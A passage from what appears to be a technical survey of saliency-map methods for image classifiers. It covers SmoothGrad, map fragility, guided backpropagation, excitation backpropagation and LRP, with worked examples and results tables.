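Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the difference between the gradients of the original function and the smoothed one. They can't compute it directly for every method, so they use the change in expected frequency as a substitute. For the ReLU network on Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. For the softplus network, whose gradient was already smoother, the gap was only 0.005. For ResNet50, a standard network with skip connections, trained on the full ImageNet, it was 0.017.

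The substitute is a weak test of faithfulness because it measures only how grainy a map is. Turning a map upside down would put the bright pixels in the wrong places but leave the expected frequency unchanged, so the gap would be zero. Integrated gradients had a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, even though it measures contribution and the plain gradient measures sensitivity. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a map is right, although a large one shows that the method has changed the map considerably.

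### Small changes to the input

Jumps in the gradient also make maps differ between photographs that look the same. In the zigzag example, raising x₂ from 0.101 to 0.103 changes the gradient from (1, 5) to (1, −5) without changing the score.

For a smooth score, the size of this effect depends on the second derivatives. If the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately

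∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. Take S = x₁x₂ at the input (2, −1), where the gradient is (−1, 2). The Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the gradient by (0, 0.1). Wang and colleagues show that, to this approximation, the gradient changes by at most the length of δ times the largest eigenvalue of H in absolute value. That eigenvalue is the strongest curvature in any direction.

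A linear score has the same gradient map for every input, but the map of a convex score can change abruptly. In the earlier two-unit network with scores 4 and 13, moving x₁ from 1.99 to 2.01 while x₂ stays at 1 changes the gradient from (2, 2) to (7, −8), while the score rises only from 5.98 to 6.07. However, the slope of a convex score never decreases as the input moves in one direction along a line, so it can't keep switching back and forth as the zigzag's slope does.

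Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured this instability on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, which left the predicted class unchanged and had little effect on the network's confidence. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether importance was measured by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

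Two random selections of 1,000 pixels would overlap by only about 2%, so the maps still overlapped more than they would by chance. Their overall shape also changed little under random noise, which suggests that regions are more reliable than individual pixels. Changes chosen to alter the map had much larger effects and could move the highlighted area to another part of the picture. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. Maps for the smaller CIFAR-10 images were more stable, which fits the researchers' argument that many tiny changes add up when an input has many pixels.

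Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after the change. On this view, the maps only reflect the network's own fragility. But a doctor who reads the bright region as the evidence for a diagnosis would get different answers for two scans that look the same.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a photograph can be altered slightly so that its map resembles that of an unrelated photograph. They did this on VGG-16 with 100 photographs for each of six methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and found similar results for three other networks. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

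Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the perpendicular a long way. For networks that use softplus instead of ReLU, and as long as the gradient doesn't get too close to zero, they prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ|·d(p, q) ≤ βC·d(p, q).

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and q are two nearby inputs with the same score, and d(p, q) is the distance between them along the surface of inputs with that score. λ is the surface's largest curvature nearby, and C depends on the network's weights. The distance along a crumpled surface can be much longer than the straight line, so two almost identical inputs can have very different maps. As β goes to infinity, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound no longer limits how much the maps can differ.

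The bound suggests a simple remedy: keep the trained weights but replace ReLU with softplus when computing the map. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well. The replacement largely restored the original maps of the altered photographs. It takes a single forward and backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy. They prove that, for a one-layer network, the result equals SmoothGrad with approximately normal noise. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two kinds of map look similar. Like SmoothGrad, softplus has the disadvantage that the map no longer describes the exact function that made the prediction.

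Agarwal and colleagues prove that the SmoothGrad maps of two inputs differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs, where G is the largest length of the gradient. In the zigzag example with σ = 0.1, moving x₂ by 0.002 can change the SmoothGrad map by at most 0.05, while the plain gradient can change by 10. This bound applies to the average over all possible noise, not to a map made from 50 copies.

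### Changing how the network is trained

Training smoother networks, such as the softplus networks of Mehrpanah and colleagues, avoids the explanation gap because their plain gradients describe the networks that make the predictions. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also made gradient maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

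Wang and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, rather than the Hessian of the class score. They report more stable maps without a significant loss of accuracy. For ReLU networks, their formula includes only the curvature from softmax, because ReLU has no curvature except at its bend, so the penalty doesn't directly target the jumps in the gradient between linear pieces.

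Adversarial training, which removed feature leakage in BlockMNIST, also makes the network respond less to small changes in the input. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined it with feature-map smoothing in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They start with a single-layer score H(w·x), where H is here a smooth function of one number. Between two inputs, the gradient changes by at most the product of the distance between them, the largest second derivative of H, and the squared length of w. Lower curvature or smaller weights should therefore give more stable maps.

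Their smoothing block blurs each feature map after the first stage of the network, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals. They trained networks normally, adversarially, and adversarially with the block, on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The table gives their results for the plain gradient. Concentration is higher when fewer pixels dominate the map. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the network's class scores, so lower values are better.

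| Measure | Images | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Imagenette | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Concentration | Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output instability | Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
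| | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated and, in a separate test, more stable when noise was added to the images. Smoothing made them more stable still under noise. But adversarially trained networks had higher output instability than normally trained ones on all three image datasets. Smoothing only partly reduced this difference, and had almost no effect on CIFAR-10.

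The largest drawback of the smoothed networks is accuracy, which fell by about 10 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by almost 30 on Imagenette. In a test that removes pixels in the order given by the map, their gradients did slightly better than those of normal networks on the two easier datasets and clearly better on Imagenette (0.19 against 0.13). All the networks were convolutional and of moderate size, so the results may differ for larger models.

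Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a scale from 1 to 5. Asked whether they trusted the model's classification based on the map, the students gave the normal networks an average of 2.02, the adversarially trained ones 3.08 and the smoothed ones 3.14. They trusted the networks with cleaner maps more, although these were about 10 percentage points less accurate.

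## Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are older methods that produce clean maps from ordinary networks without averaging or retraining. Both use a backward pass like the gradient's but treat each ReLU differently. Their maps often show crisp outlines where the gradient shows scattered dots. Researchers still use them, including in medicine. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), for example, applies guided backpropagation to a network that classifies heart recordings.

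### Three rules for a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used DeconvNet to find out what makes a feature map inside a network respond. Their network contained max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region of a feature map. The method works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record where each largest value was. These positions are called switches.
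2. In the layer of interest, set every activation except one to zero.
3. Go back one layer at a time. Put each value back in its recorded position, set negative values to zero, and apply the layer's filters in reverse.

DeconvNet sets negative values to zero because the network's feature maps are never negative after a ReLU. Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLUs.

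Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built a network without max-pooling, so it had no switches. DeconvNet produced no recognisable structure for its higher layers. They therefore combined DeconvNet's rule with the gradient's and called the result guided backpropagation. They removed negative backward signals, reasoning that these belong to neurons that lower the activation being visualised.

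In the table, y is the ReLU's input in the forward pass, R is the signal that reaches the ReLU in the backward pass, and T is the signal it passes on. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Rule | y = 2, R = 3 | y = 2, R = −3 | y = −1, R = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | T = R · 1[y > 0] | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | T = R · 1[R > 0] | 3 | 0 | 3 |
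| Guided backpropagation | T = R · 1[y > 0] · 1[R > 0] | 3 | 0 | 0 |

DeconvNet can pass a signal back through a unit that was off. In the earlier two-unit network, whose score is 2h₁ + 5h₂, h₂ is off at the input (1, 1), so the gradient there is (2, 2). DeconvNet still passes the 5 back through h₂ and gives (7, −8).

### Two classes with the same map

Guided backpropagation passes no gradient through units that were off, but it discards all evidence against a class. For example, suppose the same hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), feed two classes with scores A = 2h₁ − 5h₂ and B = 3h₁ − h₂. At the input (3, 1), both units are on.

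For class A, the backward signal is 2 at h₁ and −5 at h₂. The gradient uses both and gives 2 × (1, 1) − 5 × (1, −2) = (−3, 12). Guided backpropagation discards the −5 and gives (2, 2). For class B, the gradient is 3 × (1, 1) − (1, −2) = (2, 5), while guided backpropagation gives (3, 3).

The maps (2, 2) and (3, 3) become identical once software scales them to the same maximum. The gradients show that raising x₁ lowers the score for A and raises the score for B. The guided maps don't show this difference, and the one for A has the wrong sign for x₁.

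This failure can occur even when the score is convex. Suppose both features range from 0 to 1 and each hidden unit has a bias of 3. Both ReLUs are then always on, and class A has the linear score −3x₁ + 12x₂ − 9. Guided backpropagation still gives (2, 2). If a classifier computed the same score directly, without hidden units, guided backpropagation would have no ReLUs at which to discard anything and would give (−3, 12).

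The problem comes from negative weights after the first layer. Without them, as in the input-convex networks described earlier, the backpropagated signal reaching a ReLU is never negative, so guided backpropagation equals the gradient.

### Recovering the image from a random network

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied what these methods show in an untrained network. Its three layers are the image, a convolutional layer with ReLUs, and the class scores, and all its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. They prove that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. The true gradient in the same network looks like random noise.

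The proof considers one small patch of the image at a time. For a patch y, the map adds up

Σᵢ h(vᵢ) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0],

where wᵢ is the i-th filter and vᵢ is the weight that connects its response at this patch to the class score. For the gradient, h(v) is just v. For guided backpropagation, it is max(0, v).

The condition wᵢ·y > 0 selects the filters that were on, which are those that point towards the patch rather than away from it. Random filters lean equally often to every side of the patch's direction, so their sideways parts cancel. The average of the selected filters is therefore a multiple of the patch. Guided backpropagation adds them with weights that are never negative, so with N filters the sum is about

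N · (c²/2π) · y/‖y‖,

where c is the standard deviation of the network's weights and ‖y‖ is the length of the patch as a vector. Nothing in this formula depends on the class. In the gradient, positive and negative weights are equally common, so the multiples of the patch cancel as well and mostly noise remains.

Adding up the overlapping patches in their original positions gives back the image, assuming all patches have the same length. In a real photograph their lengths differ, so dividing by ‖y‖ would make faint patches stand out more than they should.

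A patch with two values, y = (1, 0), shows why the number of filters matters. Suppose two filters are active, (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), a multiple of the patch. If their output weights are 1 and −1, the gradient is (0, 2), which has no component along the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only the first filter and gives (2, 1). For a class with the opposite weights, it gives (2, −1). Both maps point mostly along the patch, but they still differ. With hundreds of filters, the components perpendicular to the patch average out and the difference vanishes.

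Larger patches have more sideways directions to cancel, so the number of filters needed grows with filter size. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer of 3-by-3 filters on a colour image needs at most on the order of 1,000 filters for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit's filter covers the entire image, and recovering the image becomes impractical. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat, while a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even on a smaller image, 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

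DeconvNet also produces noise in the three-layer network, because it includes filters that were off and the average of all the filters is zero. With max-pooling, DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation, because the switches send the signal back only to the largest value in each region, and that unit was usually on. This explains why DeconvNet failed for Springenberg and colleagues when there were no switches. The two methods still differ, since a region can contain several active units or none, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

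### What training changes

Trained filters are no longer spread evenly across all directions. In the first layer, many detect edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and fades from the map. Higher layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues therefore describe guided backpropagation in a trained network as partial image recovery.

They also argue that the filtering hardly depends on the class. In VGG-16, the weights leading into two randomly chosen neurons of the first fully connected layer had very similar distributions. They infer that backpropagating from any neuron in that layer gives nearly the same picture, so how a class weights the neurons makes little difference. This inference is less secure than the theorem, because two neurons can have the same distribution of weights but arrange them differently.

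Experiments on VGG-16 give more direct evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in trained networks and in networks with random weights. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, likewise found that guided backpropagation gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one. Guided Grad-CAM is meant to restore class sensitivity by multiplying the guided map by a class-dependent heatmap.

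A large distance between gradient maps doesn't show that they are informative, since two maps of pure noise also differ. The same caution applies to a test in which Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a panda photograph so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided and DeconvNet maps hardly changed. But Ghorbani and colleagues had found that gradient maps can change greatly even when the predicted class stays the same, so the panda test is better evidence that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the network's decision than that the gradient explains it.

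To find out which layers matter, Nie and colleagues used trained weights up to a certain layer and random ones after it. As they included more trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Once most of these layers were trained, randomising the fully connected layers made almost no difference. When they instead randomised a single layer, randomising an early convolutional layer had the largest effect. Randomising the first convolutional layer blurred the map, and randomising a middle one left much of the background in place.

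So the maps depend mainly on what the network's early layers have learned. Sarpong and Commey consider guided backpropagation's weak response to randomised weights one of the strongest objections to using it to explain a particular model.

### Details that reach a unit

Partial image recovery can still be useful, because the parts that survive depend on the network. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel appears in its guided maps only if an unbroken path connects it to the chosen unit. Every ReLU on the path must be active, and every derivative must be positive. A bright pixel therefore supports the unit along at least one path, but other paths may outweigh that support, as they do for x₁ in class A.

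Zeiler and Fergus found that one feature map in the fifth layer responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have little in common. Using DeconvNet, they saw that the map was responding to grass in the background. They also used DeconvNet to find flaws in the first two layers of an existing network, and correcting these improved its accuracy.

As a check, they moved a grey square across three test images. The activity in the chosen feature map dropped sharply when the square covered the region that DeconvNet had shown. However, the feature map and the class score could depend on different parts of the image. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel.

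There is also evidence that the maps depend little on the particular unit being visualized. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) ran an image through AlexNet and kept the switches and the record of which ReLUs were on. They started the backward pass from the most active neuron, from another neuron, or from a random mixture of neurons. In the deeper layers, the resulting pictures barely differed. Zeiler and Fergus had chosen images that strongly excited their feature map, so much of the information about that feature map may have come from the images rather than the backward pass.

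Mahendran and Vedaldi saw the same lack of selectivity in the plain gradient, which seems to conflict with the distances that Nie and colleagues measured. One possible explanation is that Mahendran and Vedaldi compared a few maps by eye, and gradient maps can differ pixel by pixel while covering roughly the same area. Their version of guided backpropagation, combined with a segmentation program, came close to the best available results at outlining foreground objects. The maps marked whatever object the network could recognise, regardless of the class chosen.

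### The alignment account

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the image-recovery theorem to a family of methods. They define the alignment between a map R and an input x as

α(R, x) = (R·x) / (‖R‖ ‖x‖),

which is 1 if the map is a scaled copy of the input and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Their family consists of methods that drop terms from the backward pass in a way that increases the product of the backward signal with the layer's activations. It includes guided backpropagation, RectGrad and some rules that keep only positive weights.

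The two-class example shows how this works at (3, 1):

| Class | Method | Map | R·x | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Gradient | (−3, 12) | 3 | 0.08 |
| A | Guided backpropagation | (2, 2) | 8 | 0.89 |
| B | Gradient | (2, 5) | 11 | 0.65 |
| B | Guided backpropagation | (3, 3) | 12 | 0.89 |

Without biases, R·x equals the sum of each hidden unit's activation times its backward signal. For class A, this is 4 × 2 + 1 × (−5) = 3. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so dropping the negative signal can only increase the sum, here to 8.

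Zheng and colleagues prove that, in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, every method in the family approximately returns the input. The weights need not follow a normal distribution, as long as the filters point in all directions equally. A second theorem, for deeper networks, shows that if a layer's filters are perpendicular to each other and equally long, a backward signal that matches the layer's activations gives a better-aligned map than a random signal does. Alignment in the upper layers therefore helps alignment in the lower ones. Random weights don't interrupt this, which would explain why replacing trained weights with random ones changes the maps so little.

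They tested the account on VGG-16. As they replaced the gradient's rule with guided backpropagation's in more layers, starting from the top, alignment with the photograph rose. Alignment was higher in a random network than in a trained one, whose filters are farther from perpendicular and vary more in length. Filters drawn from a ring-shaped distribution gave about the same alignment as normally distributed ones, while a distribution that favoured some directions gave significantly lower alignment.

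Zheng and colleagues present the ring result as evidence against the theory of Nie and colleagues, which they say predicts that normal weights should do better. But Nie and colleagues' theorem shows only that normal weights are sufficient, so the result is better seen as extending the theorem than as refuting it.

Replacing trained weights in the upper layers with random numbers left the maps largely intact, but setting most of those weights to zero removed much of the maps' content. This supports the idea that the maps survive randomisation because random weights still align the signal. In the higher layers, starting from only the weakest 10% of active units gave nearly the same map as starting from the strongest 10%, so a few very strong activations don't explain the effect.

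The alignment results don't establish the most ambitious claim about these maps, that they show the input information the network used in its decision. A copy of the photograph would align perfectly, and a random network, which has learned nothing, gives better alignment than a trained one.

Zheng and colleagues fed guided backpropagation maps back into a network as if they were photographs. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and compared what the last layer contributed to the decision for each map and its original image. The contributions were nearly the same for one group of images and very different for the other. The network made more errors on the second group, so the comparison can help identify when its predictions are reliable.

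They also tested networks with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains a network to associate with a chosen class. The guided maps highlighted the triggers for all four kinds of attack. For two of them, the network reproduced its decision from the map alone, while for the other two it also needed the rest of the image. This is better evidence than resemblance to the photograph, because the attacker's trigger is known. But a trigger that strongly excites the network could appear in the map whichever class is being explained, so the test doesn't show that guided backpropagation can separate evidence for one class from evidence for another.

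## Excitation backpropagation

Unlike guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at the ReLUs, excitation backpropagation discards negative weights and divides what is left into shares that add up to one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, mainly to locate objects in crowded photographs using networks trained only on image labels. They write that this goal goes beyond explaining a classifier's decision, but other researchers have since treated the maps as explanations.

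### A random walk from the output

Excitation backpropagation is based on Selective Tuning, a model of human visual attention. In that model, a signal travels down from a chosen output unit, the units in each layer compete, and only the winners pass the signal on. This produces a binary map of winners and losers. Zhang and colleagues instead select the winners probabilistically, which gives every unit a probability of winning.

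Imagine a walk that starts at the output unit for "elephant" and moves down one layer at a time. From unit i, it moves to the lower unit j with probability

P(j | i) = aⱼwⱼᵢ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖᵢ⁺,

where aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼᵢ is the weight of its connection to unit i, and w⁺ means max(0, w). The walk therefore favours units that are strongly active and have a large positive weight. It never follows a negative weight. If the sum is zero, the walk ends at unit i.

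The map shows how likely the walk is to pass through each unit:

P(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i) P(i).

Nobody has to simulate any walks, because this equation gives the exact probabilities, one layer after another. For a convolutional or fully connected layer, the calculation has five steps:

1. Set the negative weights to zero.
2. Run the layer forwards to get the total positive input of each upper unit.
3. Divide each upper unit's probability by this total.
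4. Send the results back through the positive weights, as in ordinary backpropagation.
5. Multiply the result at each lower unit by that unit's activation.

ReLU and max-pooling layers pass the signal on as in ordinary backpropagation. The whole calculation takes about twice as long as computing a gradient.

The rule assumes that activations are never negative, which is true after a ReLU but not for pixel values centred on zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop at an intermediate layer, sum the probabilities across its feature maps at each position, and enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

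### An inhibiting input that looks supportive

The two-unit network from the earlier sections has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and the score 2h₁ + 5h₂. At the input (3, 1), h₁ is 4, h₂ is 1 and the score is 13. Both inputs are positive, so the walk can continue down to the input layer.

The positive inputs to the score are 2 × 4 = 8 and 5 × 1 = 5, so the walk moves to h₁ with probability 8/13 and to h₂ with probability 5/13. From h₁ it moves to x₁ with probability 3/4 and to x₂ with probability 1/4. From h₂ it can only move to x₁, because the weight from x₂ is −2. The two features get

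- x₁: 8/13 × 3/4 + 5/13 × 1 = 11/13
- x₂: 8/13 × 1/4 = 2/13

As shown earlier, gradient times input gives (21, −8), and the −8 for x₂ is correct. The excitation map shows x₂ as weak support. Its values are probabilities, so it cannot show a negative contribution.

A feature with no effect on the score can appear in the map in the same way. The score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals 2x₁ as long as x₂ is smaller than x₁, so x₂ has no effect and its gradient is zero. But the walk still reaches x₂ through its weight of 1 into the first unit, and leaves out the weight of −1 that cancels it in the second. At (3, 1), the map is (5/6, 1/6).

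These errors come from the backward rule. The non-convexity of deep networks does not cause them, because both scores are convex and the second is linear around the input.

### Subtracting the map of "not this class"

The plain map also depends very little on the class. In the previous section, the same two hidden units fed class A, with the score 2h₁ − 5h₂, and class B, with the score 3h₁ − h₂. Only h₁ has a positive weight in each score, so both maps are (3/4, 1/4). Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem in a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, where GoogLeNet's map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra.

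Their remedy is an imaginary output unit for "not elephant", whose incoming weights are those of the "elephant" unit with the signs reversed. They subtract its map from the elephant map and set negative values to zero. Only the top layer differs between the two walks, so the contrastive map before the cut is

P₀ · (P₁ − P̄₁) · P₂ · … · Pₙ₋₁,

where P₀ selects the class, P₁ holds the top layer's probabilities, P̄₁ holds those for the reversed weights, and the other matrices belong to the lower layers. Software can subtract just below the top layer and send the difference down in a single pass.

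For class A, the reversed score is −2h₁ + 5h₂. The walk from this unit goes to h₂ and then to x₁, which gives (1, 0). Subtracting this from (3/4, 1/4) leaves (−1/4, 1/4), which becomes (0, 1/4) when negative values are set to zero.

| Score | Gradient times input | Plain map | Contrastive map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2h₁ + 5h₂ | (21, −8) | (11/13, 2/13) | (11/13, 2/13) |
| A: 2h₁ − 5h₂ | (−9, 12) | (3/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/4) |
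| B: 3h₁ − h₂ | (6, 5) | (3/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/4) |

The contrastive map is an improvement for class A, because x₂ supports the class and raising x₁ lowers its score. Class B gets the same map, even though x₁ supports class B. Subtraction doesn't change the map for the score 2h₁ + 5h₂, because the reversed unit has no positive weights and its map is therefore empty. In all these cases, the method passes no signal through the weight of −2 between x₂ and h₂, because it reverses signs only in the top layer.

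*Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) later extended the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time.

### The Pointing Game

Zhang and colleagues devised the Pointing Game to measure how well a map picks out one object among several. The tester chooses a category that is present in the photograph, computes the map for that category and finds its brightest point. The point counts as a hit if it lies on an object of that category or within 15 pixels of one. The final score is the average of the hit rates for each category. It doesn't depend on whether the network classifies the photograph correctly or whether the map covers the whole object.

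They used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07) and 40,137 from COCO, a collection with 80 categories and more crowded scenes. A difficult subset contains only cases in which the named objects cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. These are the results for GoogLeNet, in per cent:

| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
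| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre of the picture | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| DeconvNet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Excitation, plain | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Excitation, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The plain version was about as good as the gradient, so the random walk alone brought no advantage. Subtraction improved the results, and it also raised DeconvNet from 49.4% to 67.7% on the difficult VOC07 photographs. It can't help a map of gradient magnitudes, because reversing the weights changes each gradient's sign but not its size. When Zhang and colleagues removed the normalisation, which divides by each unit's total positive input, the contrastive version fell to 41.6%, slightly below the score for always pointing at the centre.

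Excitation backpropagation's lead over the gradient may come partly from the choice of layer. Zhang and colleagues used separate images to choose the best layer for their own method, but computed the main gradient maps at the pixels and blurred them. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) reported every method at its best layer. On the difficult VOC07 photographs with VGG-16, contrastive excitation scored 67.0% and the gradient 66.4%, while multiplying each activation by its gradient and summing the products scored 74.5%. With ResNet-50, contrastive excitation was well ahead of the gradient (82.2% against 70.3%) and about level with the summed products (81.9%).

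In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) criticise tests of this kind for assuming that the network bases its decision on the object and not on its surroundings. In Zhang and colleagues' own failure cases, the map for "sink" pointed to the faucet and the map for "skis" pointed to the ski poles, which they explain by noting that these objects often appear together. If the network had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was faithful even though it missed the sink. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of interpretation. When the map for "father" fell mostly on a child, they took it as a sign of what the classifier had learned about fathers.

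The contrastive map outlines whole objects poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with the correct label given, by drawing a box around the bright part of each map. The error was 57.0% for the contrastive map, 41.6% for the gradient and 38.7% for the plain excitation map. Even the fixed central rectangle in Dabkowski and Gal's similar test had a lower error than the contrastive map. Zhang and colleagues explain that subtraction usually leaves only the most distinctive part of an object. This helps when the target is small. In a task that matches phrases to regions of a photograph, the contrastive map ranked a correct region first for 21.2% of small targets, against 15.0% for the plain map and 7.6% for the gradient.

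### The same rule in layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was used to find the source tags on the horse photographs. Its basic rule divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to activation times weight, keeping the signs. In the two-unit network, the score of 13 splits into 8 for h₁ and 5 for h₂. The 8 splits into 6 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. h₂ receives 3 from x₁ and −2 from x₂, which add up to 1, so its 5 splits into 15 for x₁ and −10 for x₂. The totals are 21 for x₁ and −8 for x₂, the same as gradient times input.

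Another rule separates positive from negative contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

Here R is the relevance of a unit, and the superscripts select the positive and negative parts. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the rule of excitation backpropagation, as Samek, Montavon and colleagues point out in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016). The only difference is that the shares add up to the score instead of to one, so the map in the example is (11, 2). The same paper recommends α = 2 and β = 1 for a wide range of networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that these values worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 were more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

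*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) gives a theoretical justification for the shared rule. The method searches for a nearby input, called a root point, where a unit's relevance is zero, and assigns each feature its share of the difference in relevance. For h₂, the rule lowers only the inputs with positive weights, so x₁ goes from 3 to 2 and receives all the relevance.

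But raising x₂ from 1 to 1.5 would also switch h₂ off, and with that root point x₂ would get all the credit. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) generalize this criticism in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They prove that root points that vary with the input can justify almost any map, while locally constant ones give a result close to gradient times input. They also show that valid root points must lie in the same linear region as the input. In a small random network, every rule they tested produced some root points outside that region.

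### Why later layers stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues explain why maps made with this rule hardly depend on the class. Each layer's rule is a matrix with no negative entries, and the map is the product of these matrices applied to the signal at the top. Their theorem concerns an endless sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, of limited size, that settles towards a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns perpendicular to each other, the product approaches a matrix of rank one:

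A₁A₂A₃ ⋯ → cγᵀ.

Every column of a rank-one matrix cγᵀ is a multiple of the vector c, so multiplying the matrix by any signal v gives c scaled by the number γᵀv. The signal can therefore change the strength or sign of the map but not its pattern, and normalizing the heatmap removes differences in strength.

The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of the first matrix are arrows with no negative components, and they span a cone. Multiplying by the next matrix mixes these arrows in non-negative amounts, so the new columns lie inside the cone. Each further matrix narrows the cone until only one direction is left.

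The cone is already visible in the two-unit network. A walk that reaches h₁ leads to (3/4, 1/4), and one that reaches h₂ leads to (1, 0). Every map is a mixture of the two, so x₁ gets at least 3/4 whatever class sits on top. Now insert a layer of two units above h₁ and h₂. Suppose that the walk moves from the first new unit to h₁ with probability 3/4 and to h₂ with probability 1/4, and that the second new unit has these probabilities the other way round. The table gives the range of possible shares for x₁ as more layers of this kind are added:

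| Added layers | Lowest share of x₁ | Highest share of x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.813 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.906 |
| 5 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10 | 0.8749 | 0.8751 |

With ten added layers, every class gets practically the same map.

This can happen even when the score is convex, as in a deep network whose ReLUs are all on, which computes a linear function. Negative weights make the result wrong. In a network with no biases and no negative weights after the first layer, like some of the input-convex networks described earlier, the rule would discard nothing above the first layer. If such a network's maps for different classes were alike, the hidden units' contributions really would be alike.

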